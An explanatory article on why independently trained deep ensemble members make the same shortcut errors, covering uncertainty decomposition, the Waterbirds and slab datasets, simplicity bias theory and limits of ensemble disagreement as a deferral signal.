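# Why deep ensembles agree on shortcut errors, and methods that make their members disagree

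## Ensembles, uncertainty and shortcuts: the background

Suppose five neural networks are trained separately on the same pictures to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Given a photograph of a mallard standing on land with trees behind it, each network assigns "landbird" a probability of about 0.98. All five are wrong, very likely for the same reason. Nearly every bird in front of trees in the training pictures was a landbird, so a network could do well by detecting trees and making little use of the bird.

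People train several networks instead of one partly as a safeguard. If the networks give different answers, the training pictures probably did not determine the right one, and someone should check. If they all give the same answer, it is supposed to be fairly safe to act on it. This safeguard fails for the mallard because all five networks make the same mistake, so their agreement looks like confirmation. Two methods try to prevent this during training by making networks differ on unlabelled pictures. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), trains a second network to contradict the first. DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), trains several output heads to give independent answers and uses a few labels to choose one head.

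### Deep ensembles and why their disagreement counts as a warning

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, called members, that have the same design and are trained on the same data from different random seeds. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. Practitioners had long used groups of networks to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using deep ensembles to estimate uncertainty, with five members as the default.

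Members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order in which it trains on the examples. Older ensemble methods often add more variety through bagging, which gives each member its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues decided against bagging because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Every member of a deep ensemble therefore trains on the whole training set, including any misleading regularities in it.

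The usual argument is that disagreement between such similar networks shows where the training data left the answer open. Training pushes every member to reproduce the same labels, so the members should agree on inputs close to the training examples. Further away, the labels no longer constrain the members, and different starting points should lead to different answers. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) state this expectation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* to challenge how much it explains.

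A system can use this warning to decide when to act on its prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that it do so only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the user, and otherwise hand the input to a person or a simpler model. This is called deferral. The threshold can just as well be on disagreement, but disagreement must then be measured as a number.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

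The most common number comes from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a choice between two classes, where the model gives one of them probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. Now take an ensemble of $M$ members with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

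$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I.$$

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy of the members measures how uncertain their individual predictions are. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy labels or from inputs that do not determine the answer, and would remain even with unlimited data. The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of member. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which predictor is right. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) describes this decomposition as widely used and reports that it has drawn a fair amount of criticism.

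$I$ also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give identical probabilities. The disagreement score that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define is the sum of these divergences, without dividing by $M$.

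An example with three members shows what the number measures. The true answer is "waterbird" in every case, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Members' probabilities for "landbird" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

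Only the split vote has high mutual information. Its average prediction of 0.66 has an entropy of 0.92 bits, while each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. The difference of 0.78 bits is the mutual information, and it is high because the members make confident predictions for different classes. With three members and two classes, the maximum is about 0.92 bits, reached when two members are certain of one class and the third is certain of the other. When all three members predict 0.50, total uncertainty is at its maximum, but all of it counts as noise and none as disagreement.

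Suppose the deferral rule passes a picture to a person whenever the mutual information exceeds 0.3 bits. The rule sends the split vote to the person, so one dissenting member is enough to get the picture checked even though the ensemble's averaged answer is still wrong. The rule misses the case with three members at 0.50, but a second threshold on total entropy would catch it. Both thresholds miss the case with three members at 0.98, which is the mallard's. Its total entropy is 0.14 bits, the same as for a correct prediction made with the same confidence, so a threshold low enough to defer it would also defer all of those correct predictions.

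None of this depends on the choice of entropy. Abe and colleagues give a version of the split that uses the variance of the members' probabilities instead of mutual information, and the values for the three rows are then 0, 0 and 0.41. Any measure of disagreement is zero when the members agree. Wimmer and colleagues mention that all the members may learn the same mapping based on a misleading cue, which would leave no conflict to detect.

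### Shortcuts, and the examples on which they fail

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on. Many papers call it a "spurious feature". The standard example is a network that appears to recognise cows but fails when a cow stands on a beach, because it relied on the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

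The core feature, such as the cow, the bird or the state of the lungs, determines the label both in training and afterwards. Geirhos and colleagues call it the intended feature. In the training images of their toy dataset, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, while moons are smaller and always appear in the other two corners. A network could sort these images by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels. All three rules work on the training images and on new images made in the same way, so the data don't show that shape is the feature that whoever set the task intended.

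This situation, in which several different predictors fit the training data equally well, is underspecification. Lee and colleagues make it precise by taking all predictors whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictors the network could represent and $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$. For small $\varepsilon$, any two predictors in the set defined above give nearly the same answers on data that resemble the training data, so ordinary validation on held-out examples cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires examples unlike the training data, such as a cow on sand.

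Dividing the birds by label and by shortcut value, here the background, gives four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. A minority group is one on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, in this case waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Such examples are rare or absent in training. Average accuracy can hide failures on them. If 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, a network that looks only at the background scores 95% on average and 0% on both minority groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

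Whether minority examples are rare or absent makes a large difference. If they make up 5% of the training set, the background rule gets one training picture in twenty wrong, so the labels still contain evidence against it. If there are none, the shortcut predicts every training label correctly, which is called complete correlation. A classifier that uses only the background then belongs to $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ even at $\varepsilon = 0$, and the labelled data give no reason to prefer the bird. The choice between the two features has to come from the training procedure, which tends to favour the simplest predictive feature (the simplicity bias), or from additional data.

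### The recurring datasets

Most experiments on this subject use a handful of image datasets, nearly all of them built so that the experimenter knows what the shortcut is.

**Waterbirds** comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of a well-known collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. When Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set, so a plain average over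 the test set would give a different number.

**Waterbirds-CC** is the completely correlated version of Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues removed both minority groups from the training set, so every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land. They kept the original validation images, without labels, as data on which ensemble members can be trained to disagree.

**CelebA** contains celebrity faces annotated with forty attributes. In the usual task, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the shortcut is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The completely correlated variants, CelebA-CC, use other pairs of attributes, such as whether the mouth is slightly open (the label) and whether the person wears lipstick (the shortcut). Scores on CelebA and CelebA-CC therefore come from different tasks.

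**Coloured MNIST** adds colour to MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The name covers at least two different datasets. The original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Red or green ink matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. Since the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time, colour predicts the label better in training, and the task is not underspecified in the sense above. Pagliardini and colleagues use a version with ten classes. In training, each digit has its own colour, so shape and colour both predict the label perfectly. At test time the colours are random. A network that uses only colour would score about 10% on either test, which is chance level for ten classes but far below the 50% chance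 level for two.

**Dominoes** are images that join a digit to a second, harder picture. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built the original for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by stacking an MNIST zero on a photograph of a car for one class, and a one on a photograph of a truck for the other. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of objects and animals. Pagliardini and colleagues use this pairing and an easier one in which the second picture is a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. In training, either half of the domino is enough to predict the label. In their tests, the label depends only on the second picture and the digit is random, so a network that uses only the digit is right half the time.

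**Camelyon17** is the exception because nobody planted a shortcut in it. The images are small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets in which training and test conditions differ for natural reasons, uses it to test whether a model still works at a new hospital. Of the 455,954 patches, 302,436 are for training and 33,560 for validation, all from three hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies another 34,904 validation patches and a fifth supplies the 85,054 test patches, according to the breakdown in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain their slides, though *WILDS* infers this from earlier work on similar data. A cue for tumour that works with the training hospitals' stains may fail with the test hospital's, but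 there is no list of the patches on which it should fail. Camelyon17 therefore has no minority groups like those in Waterbirds, and the usual score is average accuracy at the test hospital.

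## Why different random seeds lead to the same feature

The five networks that took the mallard for a landbird had different random seeds. It might seem likely that at least one of them would learn to recognise the bird. The argument that they will all use the background instead has three premises:

1. Members differ only in their initial weights and in the order of the training examples.
2. What they share (architecture, loss, optimiser and data) decides which feature a network learns first.
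3. Once that feature fits the labels, little gradient is left to learn others.

If these hold, members with very different weights still use the same feature, and they make the same mistakes wherever it misleads.

The premise that ensemble members differ only by seed is true almost by construction. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) varied the initial weights and the data order separately in *Deep Ensembles*. Both made the trained networks' predictions differ, but the initial weights had a larger effect. When they fixed both, repeated runs on a TPU (Google's machine-learning chip) always produced the same function. Some differences remained on a GPU, presumably from rounding. The other two premises need more justification.

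### Simplicity bias and the slab datasets

The simplicity bias can be so strong that a network ignores harder features altogether. Testing for this bias requires a definition of "simple", so Shah and colleagues built a family of artificial datasets to define the term.

Each input is a list of numbers, 50 by default, and each number (a coordinate) is a feature. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. In a slab coordinate, the two classes alternate. A 3-slab coordinate, for example, has negative examples in the middle and positive ones on both sides. A feature is simpler if it takes fewer thresholds to separate the classes. A 5-slab coordinate takes four and a 7-slab one takes six.

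The dataset LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which ones a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. The score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear coordinate but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the slab coordinates at once. The same happened with 249 slab coordinates and one linear one. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the slabs.

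The pattern held for three types of network, three optimisers and four standard activation functions (the nonlinear step applied at each hidden unit). Making the initial weights ten times larger or smaller did not change it. The bias weakened only when Shah and colleagues started from the weights of a network that had already learned the slabs. Networks that started up to halfway between random weights and those weights still used only the linear coordinate. Even a network that started from the slab-trained weights themselves came to use the linear coordinate as well as the slabs. An ordinary random seed will almost never produce such a starting point.

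Shah and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and $d-2$ noise coordinates. After a constant number of gradient steps, a network with one hidden layer has weights on the linear coordinate roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those on the slab coordinate. The slab weights have hardly changed from their random starting values. The probability of this outcome approaches 1 as $d$ grows. If a single network avoids the bias with probability $\delta$, the chance that at least one of $M$ members avoids it is at most $M\delta$, so when $\delta$ is tiny, five members are hardly better than one.

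### Predictivity and availability

Counting thresholds works for slabs but not for photographs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead use two quantities: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They vary availability mainly by amplification, scaling a feature up relative to the others. A feature counts as amplified if it takes up much of a picture or appears in it many times.

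In the artificial data, the core feature has a predictivity of 90%. A statistically optimal classifier would weigh the core feature and the shortcut by how informative they are about the label, regardless of their scale. Deep networks relied too much on a shortcut with a predictivity of only 85% when it was amplified 64 times as strongly as the core feature. This bias grew with depth, and purely linear networks had little of it.

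Hermann and colleagues derive a matching rule for very wide two-layer networks with ReLU activations (the usual kind, which set negative values to zero), using an approximation that assumes little noise. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ measure its predictivity $\rho_i$ through $\rho_i = \Phi(\mu_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network is then more sensitive to the shortcut $s$ than to the core feature $c$ exactly when

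$$a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c.$$

$\mu$ is about 1.04 for a predictivity of 85% and 1.28 for 90%. By this rule, the shortcut wins when its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so evidence that the bias is large must come from the experiments.

The size of a feature in an image affects how much a network relies on it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. On Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. All members of an ensemble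 see the same images, so the background is equally available to each.

The architecture also affects which feature networks rely on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments on images that combine an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph. Ordinary ReLU networks relied mostly on the digit. Replacing ReLU with activation functions optimised for either the digit or the photograph shifted this preference, with no other change. Shah and colleagues had seen no such effect, but they compared only standard activation functions. The shift was partly temporary, because with enough training the networks again came to rely mainly on the simple features.

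Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of training data. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. A predictor $p$ then costs $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$ bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of its own description, $N$ is the number of examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A core feature that is more complex but more predictive than the shortcut becomes the cheaper choice when

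$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{core}}) - L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(p_{\text{shortcut}}) - D(p_{\text{core}})}.$$

If the core feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. When the two features are completely correlated, the core feature saves nothing, so no amount of data of the same kind brings about the switch. On a variant of Coloured MNIST, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order this account predicts. Every term in the formula is the same for all members of an ensemble, so it predicts that they all switch at the same number of examples.

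### How the shortcut takes over early in training

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, follow the two features through the first steps of training. In their model each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a shortcut feature $v_s$ and noise, and all the feature vectors are at right angles to one another. The label $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$. At first a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear one, and after $t$ steps the two features contribute approximately

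$$f_t(v_c) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 c\,t}{d}\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_s) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 c\,t}{d}\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

to its output. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ the input dimension and $\zeta$ a constant that depends on the activation function. Of the $n$ training examples, $n_c$ have label $c$. The shortcut value $s$ occurs in $n_{c,s}$ of these and in $n_{c',s}$ examples of the other class.

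Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures, half of them waterbirds (label $+1$), with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. For waterbirds, the last factor is 0.5 for the bird and $0.475 - 0.025 = 0.45$ for water. If the background vector is twice as long as the bird vector, its squared length is four times as large, so the background contributes $4 \times 0.45 / 0.5 = 3.6$ times as much as the bird. If the bird contributes 1, the output for a waterbird on water is $1 + 3.6 = 4.6$. For a waterbird on land, the background's contribution is negative, so the output is $1 - 3.6 = -2.6$, which already has the wrong sign.

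Majority and minority examples therefore separate early in training. Yang and colleagues used this to group training examples by the network's output after one or two passes through the data, and then sampled the small groups more often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 91.6%, so the early outputs carried information about which examples were in the minority.

Neither formula includes the initial weights. The approximations hold with high probability over their random draw, so early training follows the same course for nearly every seed. This is the most direct theoretical support for the premise that shared conditions determine which feature is learned first, although it covers only simple networks and a short initial phase of training.

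Another theorem covers the end of this phase, when the linear approximation has converged. A feature's noise-to-signal ratio is its noise divided by the length of its vector, written $R_s$ for the shortcut feature and $R_c$ for the core feature. If minority examples make up a vanishing share of the data, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples, where the target is $\pm 1$. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14.

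### Why the harder feature stays unlearned

The usual reason to doubt that a network will learn the bird after learning the background is that using the background leaves little error to correct. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the network's output for one example is the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Its size is 0.5 when the network is undecided, but only 0.02 once the background has raised the probability of the correct label to 0.98, which is 25 times smaller. Yang and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that the network keeps relying on the shortcut for the rest of training, but they argue this informally and their theorems do not cover it.

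In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) gives the same explanation and tests it on the dominoes that join a digit to a car or truck. After ordinary training, swapping the digits between the classes produced almost 100% error, while swapping the vehicles made no difference. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser, did not get networks to use the vehicles either. Yunis then trained a series of networks, each prevented from using the main weight directions of its predecessors. In the later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error of 60% or more. The networks could therefore learn the vehicles, but did so only when the digits became harder to use.

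The premise is less accurate when the shortcut leaves some training errors, because those examples still produce a large gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this case with a noisy version of LMS-7, in which the linear coordinate takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 for 10% of the examples, regardless of the label. A network that uses only this coordinate can get 95% right, but it could reach 100% using any one of the 49 7-slab coordinates. Even after a search over 180 training settings, the networks reached only 94% to 95% on test data, and shuffling the noisy coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance.

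The networks' accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The remaining gradient had mostly gone into memorising exceptions, which does not help on new examples. Yang and colleagues expect the same with small minority groups. The premise should therefore be that little gradient is left, or that the remaining gradient goes into memorising.

### The test on ensembles

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues also tested what happens when several networks vote. They used two datasets, one with a single simplest feature and one with many equally simple features.

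The first experiment again used noisy LMS-7, with 50% noise. Half the examples have a random value in the linear coordinate, and half of those values fall on the wrong side of zero, so a threshold at zero classifies 75% of examples correctly. The other 25% serve as a minority group, since the simple linear coordinate points to the wrong label while all 49 slab coordinates point to the right one. Individual networks scored about 75%, and so did ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks. Every member had learned the noisy coordinate, so they all misclassified the same examples and averaging could not correct the errors.

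The second dataset, MS-5, contains only 5-slab coordinates, all equally simple and perfectly predictive. Nothing the networks share favours one coordinate over another, so their different random initial weights led them to rely on different coordinates. Shah and colleagues kept the training set small enough for individual networks to overfit and again score about 75%. This time, ensembling improved accuracy by about 15% with five members and 20% with ten.

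This is good evidence that the seed determines which feature a network uses only when the features are about equally easy to learn, though the comparison is not perfectly clean. On MS-5, the individual networks make errors because they have too few examples. Such errors partly average out even when all members use the same feature, so some of the gain would probably have appeared even if every member had used the same coordinates. The failure on noisy LMS-7 is easier to interpret, because the slab coordinates contained everything needed to correct the errors and even an ensemble of ten networks did not use them.

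Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles of ordinary image classifiers improve accuracy as they do on MS-5, by combining several simple but noisy features such as colour and texture. If so, adding members would not make the ensemble use a harder feature such as shape.

### A theorem about low-dimensional dependence

The theorem of Shah and colleagues covers one specially built dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a more general one. They define simplicity bias without having to name the features in advance. Let $P$ project an input onto a small number of dimensions and let $P_\perp$ project it onto all the rest. A network $f$ has the bias if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the data,

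$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x),$$

and if a separate network trained only on $P_\perp x$ would still be accurate. One can thus replace almost the whole input with material from another example and the output stays about the same, although the replaced part was enough to classify by.

The theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent of one another once the label is known. A threshold separates the classes in exactly one coordinate, $x_1$, with margin $\gamma \ge 1$. At least one other coordinate also separates them perfectly, but only with a nonlinear boundary. The network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, and its initial weights are on a scale that lets it learn features from the data. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the result works out as

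$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}.$$

This formula does not include the other coordinates, however many there are. Since the limit is a single function, any two networks that meet the conditions end up computing the same function. In an infinitely wide layer, the randomness of the initial weights averages out anyway, so this result does not prove that ensembles of ordinary-sized networks are pointless. Experiments are needed to measure how much those networks differ.

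Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 whose weights they kept fixed. On Waterbirds, such a network was 91.9% accurate. It was still 91.5% accurate when they kept only three of an image's 2,048 feature dimensions and replaced the rest with another image's. They then trained a second network independently and compared the two networks' mistakes. The network that made more mistakes avoided only 2.9% of the other's. Within each class, the two networks' outputs had a correlation of 99.66%. These figures probably overstate how alike the members of a real deep ensemble would be, because all the layers of those members are trained, which gives them more room to differ.

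### Different weights can use the same feature

A well-known finding seems to contradict all this. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the members of a deep ensemble as reliably ending up in different basins, separate regions of weight space where the loss is low. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds have weight vectors nearly at right angles to each other.

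However, weights are a poor guide to what a network computes. Reordering the units of a hidden layer together with their connections changes the weight vector but not the output. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such orderings. Fort and colleagues mention that different weights can give the same function, so they compared predictions as well as weights.

Networks from different seeds also disagreed in their predictions on CIFAR-10 images more than snapshots from a single training run did. The gap was also large on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. On those photographs, a measure of divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independent networks and 0.153 for snapshots. The members of a deep ensemble are therefore different functions, which is part of why ensembles work.

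But Fort and colleagues tested on ordinary, corrupted and unrelated pictures. They did not select minority examples, in which a learned shortcut points firmly to the wrong label. A picture of a house number probably matches nothing the networks have learned, so the seed can strongly influence the answer. The trees behind the mallard, by contrast, match something that all five networks have learned. Two networks can detect trees with entirely different weights and disagree about many blurred photographs, yet both label the mallard "landbird".

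Recent studies that repeated training with several seeds have found mixed results. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image classifiers learned the same shortcuts, based on coarse image content, from one seed to the next. In speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found much more variation. Six training runs that differed only in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The best run on LibriSpeech was the worst on Common Voice. Three runs of a larger model showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

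These runs rule out the claim that seeds hardly matter on data unlike the training data. They do not refute the narrower argument about shortcuts, because total error rates do not show which cues each run relied on or whether the runs failed on the same recordings. The case for shared errors is strong when one feature is clearly easier to learn than the rest, but much weaker when several are about equally easy, as in MS-5.

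## What ensemble disagreement measures

Ensemble disagreement is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. On the mallard this estimate is close to zero, even though the labels don't determine whether the bird or the background decides the answer when the two are completely correlated in training. Disagreement can therefore be far from the actual epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for two opposite kinds of training and derives what disagreement equals in each.

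### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Young's main construction has two kinds of input, region 0 and region 1, and a hidden coin flip $J$ that is 0 or 1. In region 1 the label always equals $J$. In region 0 each label is a separate coin flip, independent of $J$. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

The training examples contain no information about $J$, so the mutual information between $J$ and the label in region 1 stays at 1 bit, its maximum, however large the training set is. A single labelled example from region 1 would reveal $J$ and remove all the uncertainty.

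Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Here the definition and the measure conflict, because the whole bit is epistemic by mutual information, but none of it is by the definition if "more data" means more from the same source. Young resolves this by dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

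When bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data, the uncertainty about the mallard's label belongs to the second part. Let $J$ stand for whether the bird or the background determines the label. Both possibilities predict the same label for every training picture, so more such pictures would not help us tell which is true, but one labelled picture of a waterbird on land would.

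Young also covers the case where a few useful examples do get into the training set. Suppose labels in region 1 differ from $J$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and a share $\eta$ of the $n$ training examples comes from region 1. The uncertainty then shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but at least a quarter of it remains as long as

$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and one useful example in a thousand, that holds up to about 780 training examples. With one in twenty, the share of minority pictures in Waterbirds, it holds only up to 15. Photographs are harder to learn from than coin flips, but Waterbirds has thousands of training pictures, so a lack of information probably isn't why networks rely on the background there. When the correlation is complete, the training data does lack the information.

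### How disagreement can vanish while uncertainty remains

In the noisy version with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats (0.53 bits). An ensemble could match this value if half its members gave label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half gave it 0.1. Each member would then represent one possible value of $J$.

Young's collapse theorem gives conditions under which training eliminates this spread. It assumes that a single predictor minimises the expected loss, that training approaches this predictor from any seed, and that the measure of disagreement is bounded, continuous and zero for identical members. As training continues, all members approach the same function, so their disagreement goes to zero however many there are. The true uncertainty does not change, because it depends only on the problem.

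The theorem applies to networks that train on many simulated problems, each with its own $J$. Since the data from region 0 contain no information about $J$, the best prediction for region 1 is always 0.5, and every member learns to predict it. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks this way, their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Even the early disagreement came only from the random initial weights.

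Large models may show a similar effect for another reason. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers ensembles whose members are themselves averages over many smaller models. As each member averages over more models, the differences between members shrink towards zero. For example, random forests average many decision trees, and forests with more trees disagree less with one another.

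The collapse theorem does not quite match the mallard example. The members of Young's ensemble all predict 0.5, which a threshold on total entropy would still catch, but the five bird classifiers all predict 0.98. The bird classifiers also trained on one fixed dataset that many different predictors fit, which is closer to Young's other case.

### Disagreement as leftover initialisation

The other case is a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with more weights than training examples. Training minimises the squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each member starts from independent normal weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, the initialisation scale.

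The gradient is always a combination of the training inputs. Training can therefore change $w$ only within the span of those inputs, meaning the set of all their combinations. Whatever part of the initial weights lies outside the span stays there unchanged. If $P_N x$ is the part of an input $x$ outside the span, the variance of the members' outputs at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = \alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2.$$

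The variance is zero inside the span because the training data determine the output there. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 members with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and found a median error of 1.9% over a wide range of $\alpha$.

Suppose someone's prior over the true weights is normal with standard deviation $\tau$. The correct posterior variance at $x$ is then $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, it is a hundred times too small. Practitioners choose $\alpha$ to make training work well, so there is no reason to expect it to match $\tau$.

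Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty is right about the size of the disagreement but too strong about how it ranks inputs. In this model, the ensemble's variance ranks inputs exactly as the correct variance does, and a rule that defers the most uncertain 5% of inputs depends only on this ranking. Shortcuts cause a different problem, which involves the ensemble's average output.

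### An example with two features

The following example uses the same formula as Young's example. Each input has two numbers, the shortcut feature followed by the core feature. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the training inputs are $y(3, 1)$. In training, both features have the same sign as the label, and the shortcut is three times as large in magnitude.

Any weights with $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit these data perfectly. The members' average weights, $(0.3, 0.1)$, are the smallest that do. Members differ from this average only along the direction $(1, -3)$, in which the training inputs never vary.

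Two test inputs, $(3, -1)$ and $(0, -1)$, have the true label $-1$. In the first, the two features conflict, as they do for the mallard. The average output is $0.3 \times 3 - 0.1 = 0.8$, which has the wrong sign. The part of this input outside the span is $(0.6, -1.8)$, which has length 1.90, so the standard deviation is $1.90\alpha$. In the second, the shortcut is absent, and the average output is $-0.1$, which has the right sign.

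| Test input | Average output | Standard deviation | Members correct at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Members correct at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, -1)$, features conflict | 0.8 | $1.90\alpha$ | about 0.001% | 34% |
| $(0, -1)$, shortcut absent | −0.1 | $0.95\alpha$ | 85% | 54% |

The variance is four times as large on the conflicting input $(3, -1)$ as on $(0, -1)$, yet at $\alpha = 0.1$ practically all members choose the same wrong class for it. Their average output is more than four standard deviations from zero, so the variation almost never changes the sign of a member's output. On $(0, -1)$ the majority is right, but the average is only about one standard deviation from zero, and about 15% of members dissent. An ensemble of five would contain at least one dissenter about 55% of the time on $(0, -1)$ and almost never on $(3, -1)$.

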